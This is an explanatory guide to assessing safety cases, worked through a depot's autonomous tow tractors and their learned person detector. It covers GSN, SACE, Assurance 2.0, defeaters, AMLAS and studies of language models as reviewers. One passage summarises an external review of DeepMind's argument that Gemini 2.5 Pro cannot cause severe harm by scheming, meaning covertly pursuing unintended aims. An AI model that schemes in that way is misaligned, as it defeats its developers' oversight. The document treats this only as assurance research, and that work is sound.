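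At the depot, the assessor could explain that thermal cameras can detect people in the dark but may struggle near heaters. But recommending a thermal camera would be design advice, and would give the assessor a stake in the result.

An assessor's findings can come close to advice. If the assessor reports that the safety case has no evidence about people without vests, the manufacturer can easily work out what to do next. But the manufacturer still chooses whether to collect more images, add another sensor or require vests on the floor, and has to argue that the choice is good enough. Abbott Risk Consulting go further and expect assessors to recommend corrective action. The two guides are compatible if the recommendation describes what is missing and leaves the remedy open, which seems the safer practice.

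### Britain's roadmap for AI assurance

In September 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to improve the market for outside checks on AI of all kinds, from recruitment software to vehicles. The roadmap counted over 524 companies in the wider AI assurance market, with an estimated 12,500 employees, but described the quality of their services as unclear.

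Assurance firms told the department that they struggled to find people with the right mix of knowledge, which might include machine learning, law and standards. They rely on in-house training, partly because existing courses are of little practical use to auditors. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of them.

DSIT found that firms under review withhold information that assessors need. They may worry about commercial secrets, or they may not know what an assessor requires and fear sharing too much. The roadmap proposes guidelines on what to share, and secure computing environments where an outsider can test a model without taking a copy. Either measure would help the depot's assessor gain access to the detector.

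Accreditation means checking that an organisation is competent to certify, test or inspect. DSIT judged the market too immature to accredit assurance firms in general and chose to develop a profession first, though it thought that setting up a regulated professional body straight away might also be premature. UKAS has been working on the narrower task of accrediting bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Seven such bodies were close to completing the process in September 2025. Such a certificate would show the depot that the tractors' manufacturer manages its AI work in an orderly way, but not whether the detector can detect people.

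The main step since then has been a consortium under BCS, the chartered institute for IT. The consortium has an initial term of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should produce in that time, including a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for access to information. BCS had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, so it is not neutral on whether they should be.

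In July 2026, a month after the minister announced the consortium, a new prime minister abolished DSIT. Responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Penketh reported in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was still waiting to hear which department would take on the consortium. Work has continued. In September the institute's deputy president, quoted in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026), described a profession whose boundaries and career routes were still forming. On 30 November Buckley (2026) called delivery of the roadmap "well underway" in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, though Buckley works for techUK, a trade association that is helping to deliver it. For now, the depot has to judge an assessor's knowledge of machine learning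 for itself.

### How much rigour

Assessors never have time to check everything, so they have to decide what to check most closely. The ISA Working Group base this decision on two judgements: how likely the safety case is to contain errors that matter for safety, and how much harm the system could do at worst. The decision does not depend on the risk claimed in the safety case, because the assessor has to check that claim.

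Suppose the manufacturer claims that the detector misses one person in a thousand and that the scanner misses one in ten thousand of those. With 500,000 encounters a year, both safeguards would fail together 500,000 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. But suppose the detector really misses 1,495 people a year, as in the earlier example with the vests, and that the scanner misses one in a hundred of them because many are crouching or half hidden behind carts, where it does badly too. Both safeguards would then fail together about 15 times a year, 300 times as often as claimed. An assessor who used the manufacturer's figure to decide how closely to examine the safety case might give it only a quick read, and so miss the mistakes that made the tractors look safe.

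New technology, a complex system, weak safety management and a developer whose earlier safety cases were poor are among the factors that make serious errors more likely. Reusing old components can also lead to errors, because the new team may not fully understand them. Inexperienced developers make mistakes through unfamiliarity, while very experienced ones can become complacent. To judge the worst harm the system could cause, the assessor considers past accidents with similar systems and how far safety depends on active measures. The tractors depend on sensors and brakes that have to work every time, whereas a fence would protect people from the tractors without having to operate.

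The rigour of an assessment depends on its coverage and depth as well as the choice of method. Coverage is how many strands of the safety argument the assessor examines, and depth is how far the assessor follows each strand from the top-level claim towards the raw evidence. Reading every summary in the tractors' safety case but no test data would give full coverage and no depth. An assessor who spent a month on the detector but never asked about wet floors would have examined one strand in depth and missed another. The ISA Working Group consider full coverage typical for complex, new or high-risk systems, and sampling appropriate for low-risk systems or modest changes to established ones.

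Methods vary in the same way. For a calculation, the assessor can check whether the answer looks plausible or repeat the calculation by a different method. For a test, the assessor can glance at the results or examine how the testers chose the conditions, what they left out and how they ran the test. The assessor should plan for the depth of evidence they would need to be satisfied. If the safety case does not go that deep, the assessor reports this as a weakness rather than lowering the standard.

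### An outline plan for the tow tractors

The following plan gives the assessor's team 50 working days. Most parts of the system could contribute to a death, so the team divides its time mainly by how likely errors are in each part.

| Part of the safety case | Likelihood of serious error | Worst harm | What the team does | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards and safety requirements | Medium: familiar hazards, but a new site | Death | Examines all of them; visits by day and night to look for missing ones | 8 |
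| Learned detector | High: new technology | Death | Goes down to individual images; recomputes the results and runs new tests | 18 |
| Laser scanner | Low: certified and well established | Death | Checks the conditions on the certificate; goes deeper into anything that could defeat scanner and camera together | 5 |
| Braking code | Low: certified | Death | Checks the certificate; follows a few requirements through to their tests | 3 |
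| Updates and monitoring | Medium: procedures still new | Death | Reads the procedures; follows one past update from start to finish | 4 |
| Cart couplings | Low: simple mechanism | Injured finger | Checks that the argument is credible | 1 |
| Meetings and reports | | | | 5 |
| Reserve | | | | 6 |

The plan also names the team, justifies its competence and independence, and lists what the team needs from others. For example, the manufacturer might have to deliver the images and the network by the end of week two, with the report due a week later for every week of delay. Without such terms, late documents would leave the team less time to read them.

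Any comments the assessment team makes on drafts of the safety case can inform the final assessment but do not replace it, because the team's opinion applies only to the final version. The ISA Working Group encourages assessors to raise potentially important concerns informally while there is still time to act on them. The client may comment on a draft of the assessment report but may not veto it or require changes.

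The first version of any plan is partly a guess. If the team finds in week three that the scanner cannot detect people kneeling behind carts, the safety argument has to rely more on the detector, and assessing the scanner will take more than the planned five days. The contract should therefore allow the assessor to revise the plan as findings come in.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaping fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air duct, a danger created by design decisions made decades earlier. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that a careful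 one would have exposed the danger.

The Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser for this work, the company QinetiQ, whose organisational separation from BAE Systems would have satisfied any standard. But according to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ never clarified its role, did not read BAE Systems' reports, and supported the work anyway. Anyone who went through the list of hazards in the safety case would have noticed that about 40 percent were still open and another 30 percent were unclassified.

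Haddon-Cave also found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. In effect, they decided how much effort to make based on the conclusion they expected the safety case to reach. The ISA Working Group later reviewed its code of practice against Haddon-Cave's report. A written remit and a plan listing the documents to read would at least have made it obvious that QinetiQ had not read them.

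### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. A contributor to the ISA Working Group's written answers argues that ordinary safety analysis could have identified the problem. Relying on pilots to deal with a failed sensor, when they knew little or nothing about MCAS, should have stood out as a significant risk.

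The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid and managed them. The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. Some of the employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about this, but the committee found no sign that the FAA heard of it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf said they perceived potential undue pressure.

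The FAA's own staff were independent of Boeing but did not know enough about MCAS, which Boeing had made much more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had been inadequately aware of how MCAS worked. Congress tightened the rules in 2020 but kept delegation, presumably because the FAA could not certify an airliner without the manufacturer's expertise.

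### Independence or knowledge of the system

Abbott Risk Consulting recommend accepting less independence to get the right expertise if a client cannot get both. A good argument for this is that a client can see that an assessor works for the manufacturer and allow for it, perhaps by asking somebody else to review the report. It is much harder to see that an assessor has not understood the detector, because a report by someone who missed a problem looks much like a report on a system without one.

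The 737 MAX is a counterexample to the argument for putting expertise first, since the knowledge existed but did not reach the people who needed it. An expert under pressure can keep quiet, and the client may be no better at detecting this than at detecting ignorance. So the argument holds only if the expert can speak up without risking their career. The terms on payment and escalation are meant to make that possible.

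For the tow tractors, the depot may not have to choose between an independent assessor and a knowledgeable one. Universities and other companies with no stake in the manufacturer have general expertise in image detectors. Only the manufacturer's engineers know the details of this particular detector, such as which images they threw away and which failures they fixed late, but an outside specialist with enough access and time can learn much of this by running the network and interviewing the people who built it. If the depot pays for an outside assessor but lets the manufacturer withhold the images, the assessor will be independent but won't know enough about the detector to make that independence useful.

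An assessor who stays with a system for years learns more about it, but may also grow used to its faults and friendly with its developers. Abbott Risk Consulting favour continuity throughout a project, while the ISA Working Group consider it unreasonable to expect one person to stay for more than a few years. The depot could keep its lead assessor and bring in a different machine-learning specialist for each major retraining of the detector. The new specialist would need a few extra days to learn the system, but would have no earlier approval of their own to defend.

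## Reviewing the assurance case

The depot's assessor now has a plan, access to the detector and a copy of the manufacturer's safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers can spend most of their time working out what the argument is and end up commenting only on its presentation.

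### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the scanner stops the tractor in time". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as the record of a braking trial. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge from what people know or assume to the claim. The context is the set of conditions in which a claim should hold, and an assumption is something the author relies on without proving it.

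The most common notation for drawing them is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which arranges them as a tree with the main claim at the top:

| GSN element | What it is | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Rectangle |
| Strategy | How the author breaks a claim into smaller ones | Parallelogram |
| Solution | Evidence | Circle |
| Context | Conditions or definitions | Rounded rectangle |
| Assumption | Something the author takes as true | Oval marked "A" |
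| Justification | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Oval marked "J" |

An arrow with a solid head runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and an arrow with a hollow head runs from a claim to its context or assumptions. A small diamond under a claim means the author has not supported it yet.

Reviewers can easily skip the context that limits a claim. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a GSN safety case for SimLingo, a camera-based driving system that also takes instructions in ordinary language. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and one of the context boxes beside it states that SimLingo runs in a simulator. Someone who read only the top claim might think it covered real roads.

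### The tow tractors' argument

Much shortened, the manufacturer's argument looks like this:

- Top claim: the tractors do not strike people in their path.
  - Context: 50 tractors with version 4 of the detector, on the indoor floor, by day and by night.
  - Assumption: no tractor tows more than two tonnes.
  - Strategy: argue from the three safeguards.
    - Detector claim: the detector detects a person in the path early enough for the tractor to stop.
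      - Evidence: a test report in which the detector missed 20 of 20,000 people, or one in a thousand.
    - Scanner claim: the scanner stops the tractor for anyone the detector misses.
      - Evidence: the scanner's certificate, and trials in which the tractor stopped within six metres. The scanner triggers the brakes at seven.
    - Rules claim: the depot's rules prevent people from stepping out so close to a tractor that it could not stop.
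      - Evidence: the written rules and the staff training records.

The GSN standard recommends reviewing an argument in four steps. The reviewer makes sure they understand it, checks its form, checks that the author has expressed it fully and clearly, and then tries to defeat it. Checking the form means looking for circular arguments, unsupported claims and evidence with no clear purpose. The assurance argument for the tractors would pass that check but still contains two serious flaws, and finding them takes some knowledge of tractors and of the depot.

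### Is the top claim precise?

Taken literally, the top claim is false if a tractor strikes one person in a thousand years, so no evidence could support it. The manufacturer could instead claim that the fleet strikes people at no more than a stated rate that the accountable person has accepted. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) ask for claims precise enough to turn a safety requirement into a measurable property of the model.

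"Path" also needs a definition. Carts cut the corner when a tractor turns, so they can hit somebody standing to one side, clear of the tractor itself. If "path" means the strip of floor in front of the tractor, the claim does not cover this person.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a real case. Google DeepMind had argued that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

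### Does the split leave anything out?

One way to test a split is to assume that all the smaller claims are true and then try to describe an accident. Suppose the detector spots everyone in time, the scanner works and the staff follow the rules. A tractor could still hit somebody if the detector's signal never reached the brakes, because the detector claim covers only detection. The manufacturer needs another claim, that the tractor brakes whenever the detector reports a person.

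Splitting a claim into sub-claims can fail even when there is no obvious gap between them. MISRA, a British consortium that writes guidelines for vehicle software, drew a GSN argument for road transport with separate claims about the vehicle, its occupants and the road network. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) warns that all three claims could be true and the top claim still false. The parts might interact unexpectedly, or one organisation might have relied on a wrong assumption about another's work.

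### Does the evidence bear on the claim?

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes between a measurement and the useful claim someone wants to draw from it. For the detector, the measurement is that it missed 20 of 20,000 people, and the useful claim is that it detects people early enough for the tractor to stop. A reviewer who compares the two will notice that the test report does not mention distance.

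The tractor needs six metres to stop, so detecting a person three metres away is no help. Suppose the assessor asks for the results by distance and gets these:

| Distance to the person | People in the test images | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 metres | 18,000 | 4 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 6 to 8 metres | 2,000 | 16 | 1 in 125 |
| All | 20,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |

Only the middle row is relevant to the claim, and its miss rate is eight times the reported rate. If that rate applied to all 500,000 encounters a year, the scanner would have to deal with 4,000 people instead of 500. The true number could be lower, because the camera takes several pictures as the tractor approaches. But if the detector misses someone in one picture, it may well miss them in the next, which looks almost the same.

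Barrett and colleagues found a similar gap at DeepMind. They judged that the company's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, about the model's abilities in real use.

### What would defeat the argument?

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of an argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack:

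- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as an accident book that records a tractor bumping a worker's leg in May.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, for example because the testers threw out blurred images beforehand.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. The evidence may be sound, but the claim does not follow from it. The missing distances are an example.

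DeepMind's argument relied partly on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty code. CrowdStrike is a strong counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, which shows that defeaters need checking too.

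The reviewer should write down every defeater, including those that turn out to be wrong. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record with the reason for the doubt, the assumptions behind it and how much it could weaken the argument. Recording the reason matters most when somebody dismisses a defeater, because it lets a later reviewer check whether the dismissal was justified.

Looking for defeaters does not replace looking for hazards. According to *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), the NASA researcher Graydon found that people use "defeater" for hazards and failures as well as for flaws in reasoning. A long list of things that could go wrong with a tractor, for example, may not include any flaws in the argument that the tractor is safe.

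### Which assumptions does nobody check?

The safety argument for the tractors contains one stated assumption, that no tractor tows more than two tonnes. The assessor can ask who checks this and how they would know if it stopped being true. Suppose the manufacturer answers that the depot limits the loads, but the depot's rules contain no weight limit because the manager believes that a tractor weighs its load and will not move if the load is too heavy. The assessor then reads a month of dispatch notes and finds that three-tonne loads are common.

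In the trials, the one-tonne tractor pulled two tonnes of carts. It travelled one metre before the brakes took hold and five metres while braking. With three tonnes of carts, the total weight rises from three tonnes to four, and the same brakes need about 5 × 4/3 = 6.7 metres. The whole stop then takes about 7.7 metres, but the scanner triggers at seven, so the tractor can hit a person even if the scanner detects them perfectly. The overload also leaves the detector almost no margin, because the manufacturer designed it to detect people up to eight metres away. Using two different sensors does not protect against this, because both depend on the same brakes.

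Nobody at the depot or the manufacturer has been careless in their own work. MISRA observe that, on the roads, no single organisation is responsible for checking that everyone's assumptions fit together, and would like each organisation to write down what it assumes about the others. The manufacturer did that here, but it helped only because somebody checked the dispatch notes.

### SACE

Starting from a standard pattern would have helped the manufacturer avoid some of these gaps. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, provide a set of GSN patterns and a process for producing the evidence to fill them. They work at the University of York, and they published version 1.1 in July 2026, four years after the first issue. The process has eight stages, here with examples from the depot:

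| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define the floor, the lighting, the loads and the people |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Someone steps out from behind a cart at a junction, and the tractor decides to carry on |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Tractors slow to walking pace at blind junctions |
| 4. Safety requirements | Derive detection and stopping distances for each sub-system |
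| 5. Design | Justify the choice of a camera plus a scanner |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Deal with a power fault that would disable both sensors |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Show what happens if a tractor rolls into the dark yard |
| 8. Verification | Show by testing or mathematical proof that the system meets its requirements |

The developer fills in an argument pattern at the end of each stage and may have to return to earlier stages after working on later ones. The overall pattern splits the top claim into safety inside the operating context and safety outside it. The tractors' argument has no claim about safety outside the operating context, and a reviewer who compared it with the pattern would see that at once.

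The patterns also contain black squares called assurance claim points. At each one, the developer has to add a separate argument for trusting a particular item. For example, a list of hazards needs an argument that the list is complete.

Stage 1 might have exposed the overloaded carts. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers can describe the operating domain too coarsely. For a shuttle bus that drives among pedestrians, the description should distinguish children from adults. For an office robot, it should include what doors are made of, since some sensors cannot detect translucent doors. Similarly, the depot's description should include the weight of the carts.

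Most of the changes in version 1.1 concern Stage 8. The developer now produces a strategy, a plan, a log and a set of results. In the plan, the developer has to justify the tests before anyone runs them and argue that they cover enough of the operating domain and enough rare but dangerous events. A developer following version 1.1 would have had to explain why only a tenth of the people in the detector's test images were far enough away to matter.

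SACE assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". It stops at deployment, and it deals with one autonomous system at a time, although the depot has 50 tractors sharing the same aisles. It leaves learned components to AMLAS, a companion method. A developer could fill in every pattern with poor evidence, so a complete set of diagrams shows only that the argument has the right parts.

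### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) is stricter about the reasoning itself. In their method, an author can build an argument from only five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by turning "safe" into a maximum accident rate.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as braking on the test track with braking at the depot.
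- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Calculation works out one value from others, such as a stopping distance from speed and weight.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to evidence.

Each step should normally be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. Where this depends on a condition, the author states that condition as a "side-claim". To split the tractors' top claim, the manufacturer would have to write a side-claim such as "these three claims cover every way in which a tractor could strike a person in its path". Having to write and defend that side-claim would probably lead the manufacturer to think of the brakes.

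Bloomfield and Rushby also want the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion. The case's author therefore has to refute every defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that until then, the case is incomplete and does not support its top claim. That paper also proposes a way to choose which defeaters to tackle first, since new ones can turn up after a system is in use.

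To weigh evidence $E$ for a claim $C$, an author using Assurance 2.0 asks how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure is the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose a good detector would pass the manufacturer's test 95 percent of the time. A detector that is poor at long range might still pass 60 percent of the time, because most of the people in the images are close. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. An assessor who began with even odds would be only 61 percent sure that the detector was good after it passed. If all the images showed people at least six metres away, the poor detector might pass just 5 percent of the time. The ratio would then be 19, and the assessor would be 95 percent sure after a pass.

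Confidence in the separate claims also has to add up to confidence in the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a cautious method that assumes the worst about how the doubts combine. If the doubts about the smaller claims are $d_1$ to $d_n$, then

$$\text{doubt about the top claim}\le d_1+d_2+\dots+d_n$$

An assessor who is 95 percent sure of each of three claims can be at least 85 percent sure of the top claim, provided it follows from those three. If the case omits a necessary claim, such as one about the signal to the brakes, the 85 percent figure is meaningless. These percentages are personal degrees of belief, which differ from the statistical confidence that comes from a number of tests.

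### Bloomfield and Rushby's warnings about AI

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people assuring AI may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to explain their conclusions to the public. The paper is mostly about frontier AI companies, but much of it applies to the depot.

They worry that people draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, around the algorithm instead of everything that affects safety. The weight of the carts has nothing to do with the neural network, but it matters as much to safety as the network's miss rate. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to implement the safety requirements correctly, and they trace the accidents to the requirements themselves or the analysis behind them. If that holds for tractors, an assessor should spend a good part of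 the review near the top of the argument, even though the detector at the bottom is the novel part.

They also say that the usual ways of testing AI, such as deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, give very low confidence, and that developers of critical systems cannot get enough confidence by doing more of the same tests. They prefer to back up the learned component with a simpler, well-understood one, as the depot does with its scanner. But they caution against assuming that two different components fail independently, and the overloaded carts show how that assumption can be wrong.

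### Leveson's criticism

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) argues that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that a tractor is safe will look for tests it has passed, and they can nearly always find some. Leveson would prefer engineers to try to show that a system is unsafe, because they would then look for ways it could hurt people. Leveson also complained that the literature had plenty of advice on writing safety cases but little data on whether safety cases worked.

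Supporters of safety cases have accepted much of this. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. They make doubt part of the method by using defeaters and counter-cases, which are full arguments for the opposite conclusion. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the Nimrod accident, wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their authors would start from the dangers.

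A more direct reply is that somebody eventually has to decide whether the tractors may run, and a list of dangers does not settle that question. The accountable person needs a reason to think that the remaining risk is tolerable. That reason will be an argument whether or not anyone writes it down, but writing it down at least lets critics challenge it.

This supports having a safety case, but it does not show that adding defeaters removes the bias. The people who write a case can choose doubts that they already know how to answer. *Defeater Cards* calls these "confidence-inflating" defeaters. Whether defeaters reduce the bias seems to depend on who raises them, which is a good reason to give the job to an independent assessor. Barrett and colleagues worked this way when they followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that DeepMind's system was not safe to deploy.

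### Evidence on reviews and confidence scores

Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's safety case as a demonstration. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns, then worked through it with Assurance 2.0. They found undefined terms, unresolved defeaters and weak evidence, and they built three counter-cases. A good test of safety-case reviews would instead be to plant known flaws in realistic cases, give them to reviewers using different methods, and count the flaws each group finds.

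So outsiders with a modest budget can find problems that matter. But nobody knows how many flaws the case contained, so the review gives no detection rate. No second team reviewed the case without Assurance 2.0, so the results do not show how much the method helped. Bloomfield, who took part in the review, is one of the method's inventors. Some problems were visible very early, and the reviewers say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information.

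Two of the reviewers used likelihoods to weigh DeepMind's evidence, as in the detector example above. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but the results were "not directly useful". The team left numbers out of the main report because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

Other researchers have gone further in quantifying confidence in an assurance case. *Certus* (2025) is a language for calculating it, in which a defeater lowers confidence in the claim it attacks. An automatic check confirms that the formulas obey 12 rules for handling defeaters. Rules like these can prevent absurd results, such as a new doubt raising confidence, but they cannot show that a score of 0.9 deserves more trust than a score of 0.8.

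*An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, found that earlier methods of this sort could produce implausible results. The inventors had usually supported their methods with a worked example that gave sensible results, rather than a controlled experiment. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate confidence scores to create "an illusion of rigor". For the tractors, the assessor would do better to report the weakest claims in words than to give the operations director a single percentage.

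### Language models as authors and reviewers

Safety cases consist mostly of text, so researchers have tried using language models to write and review them. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang used the models to write a safety case for a self-driving system. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes using them to look for defeaters in two case studies. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) asked whether there was "any science behind the buzz" and concluded that a definite answer would need more research.

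In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) raises the possibility that people produce good cases because they struggle with them, which is a reason to be careful about having AI write them. An engineer who has to explain why the tractor stops in time may discover that nobody knows what the carts weigh. If a model writes a fluent explanation instead, the engineer may never find this out. Bloomfield thinks engineers should justify using AI for now, but expects that they may later have to justify not using it.

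In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases. They used the four review steps from the GSN standard and three styles of instruction, and ran each combination five times, which gave 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

The models were better at checking form than at criticising arguments. With step-by-step instructions, DeepSeek-R1's usefulness ratings averaged between 1.5 and 2 on form but about 3 on criticism and defeat, where lower is better. One of the cases, for an infusion pump, used the label "G3" for two different claims, only one of which lacked support. Gemini wrongly reported that both were unsupported. Models also flagged references to outside documents that they had not been given.

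The models disagreed about how good each case was. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Human experts may disagree too, but the researchers did not ask a panel of them to score the same cases. They also had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they could not calculate an error rate. All four models are well behind those available in late 2026.

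*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a newer study from medicine, does give error rates. Researchers could measure them because they had inserted the faults themselves, into records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. They gave the records to six language models. A majority vote of the models caught 87 percent of the faults, a conventional rule-based program caught 71 percent, and the two together caught 97 percent.

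The benchmark's original grading program caught 91 percent overall, but it accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. An agent that skips the check can still reach the right decision, but it lacks the evidence for it. Reviewers of safety cases look for a similar fault, a conclusion that may be true but lacks proper support. A clinical record is shorter than a safety case and has clearer rules, so the percentages may not apply to safety cases.

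The depot's assessor could run a small version of this test by planting ten flaws in a copy of the tractors' safety case, counting how many a current model finds and how many false alarms it raises, and then deciding how far to rely on it. A model would probably help find duplicate labels and unsupported claims, and suggest defeaters the assessor had not thought of. It might well flag that the test report does not mention distance, but it could not identify that the carts weigh three tonnes unless somebody thought to give it the dispatch notes.

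## Checking the requirements, data and training of a learned component

The tractors' safety case claims that the detector detects people early enough for a tractor to stop. Whether that is true depends on how the manufacturer specified, trained and tested the network. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the companion to SACE, is a method for organising the evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) updated it. AMLAS has six stages, and at the end of each the developer fills in part of a GSN argument. The last two columns of the table below apply the stages to the depot.

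| Stage | What the developer produces | What the assessor samples | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the detector's role; the safety requirements that fall to the detector | One hazard, followed down to a requirement on the detector | The requirement relies on a scanner that does less than the developer assumed |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the network, with reasons | One target, recalculated from the tolerable accident rate | The developer borrowed the target from another project |
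| 3. Data | Data requirements, three data sets and a log of how the team made them | Random images and labels, plus the rarest conditions | Everyone in the images wears a vest |
| 4. Model learning | The network, a development log and internal test results | The network on one tractor, traced back to its training run | Nobody knows which data trained it |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers have never seen | The raw outputs, and the list of people with access to the data | The developers fix the failures and retest on the same images |
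| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions and the results of tests on the real hardware | A batch of test images, run again on a tractor | The network on the tractor is a compressed copy that performs worse |

Developers rarely go through the stages once in order. A failed test in stage 5 may send them back for more images, or show that a requirement was wrong.

### A failure budget for the detector

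AMLAS takes the tolerable risk as given, so somebody has to supply it. Suppose, for illustration, that the accountable person at the depot accepts one strike in ten years across the whole fleet. The fleet has 500,000 encounters a year, or 5 million in ten years, so the limit is 1 strike in 5 million encounters, or 2 in 10 million.

A strike happens when the detector misses a person and the scanner then fails as well:

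$$P(\text{strike})=P(\text{detector misses})\times P(\text{scanner fails}\mid\text{detector misses})$$

The last term counts only the encounters in which the detector has already missed somebody. If the scanner fails in 1 of every 1,000 of those, the detector's share is

$$P(\text{detector misses})\le\frac{2\times10^{-7}}{10^{-3}}=2\times10^{-4}$$

The detector may therefore miss the person in 2 encounters out of 10,000, or about 100 a year.

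This budget depends heavily on the scanner's failure rate. If the scanner failed in only 1 of 10,000 such cases, as the manufacturer claims, the detector could miss 2 encounters in 1,000. If it failed in 1 of 100, as in the earlier example, the detector could miss only 2 in 100,000. An assessor should find out where the scanner's figure comes from before spending days on the detector. The calculation also makes no allowance for worn brakes or a lost signal, so a real budget would reserve a share for them.

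### A miss in one image and a miss in one encounter

The manufacturer's test report counts misses in single images, but the budget is for whole encounters. The detector should first detect a person at 8 metres, and braking has to start by 6 metres. A tractor travelling at 4 metres a second covers those 2 metres in half a second. In that time, a camera taking 24 images a second gives the network 12 chances to detect the person.

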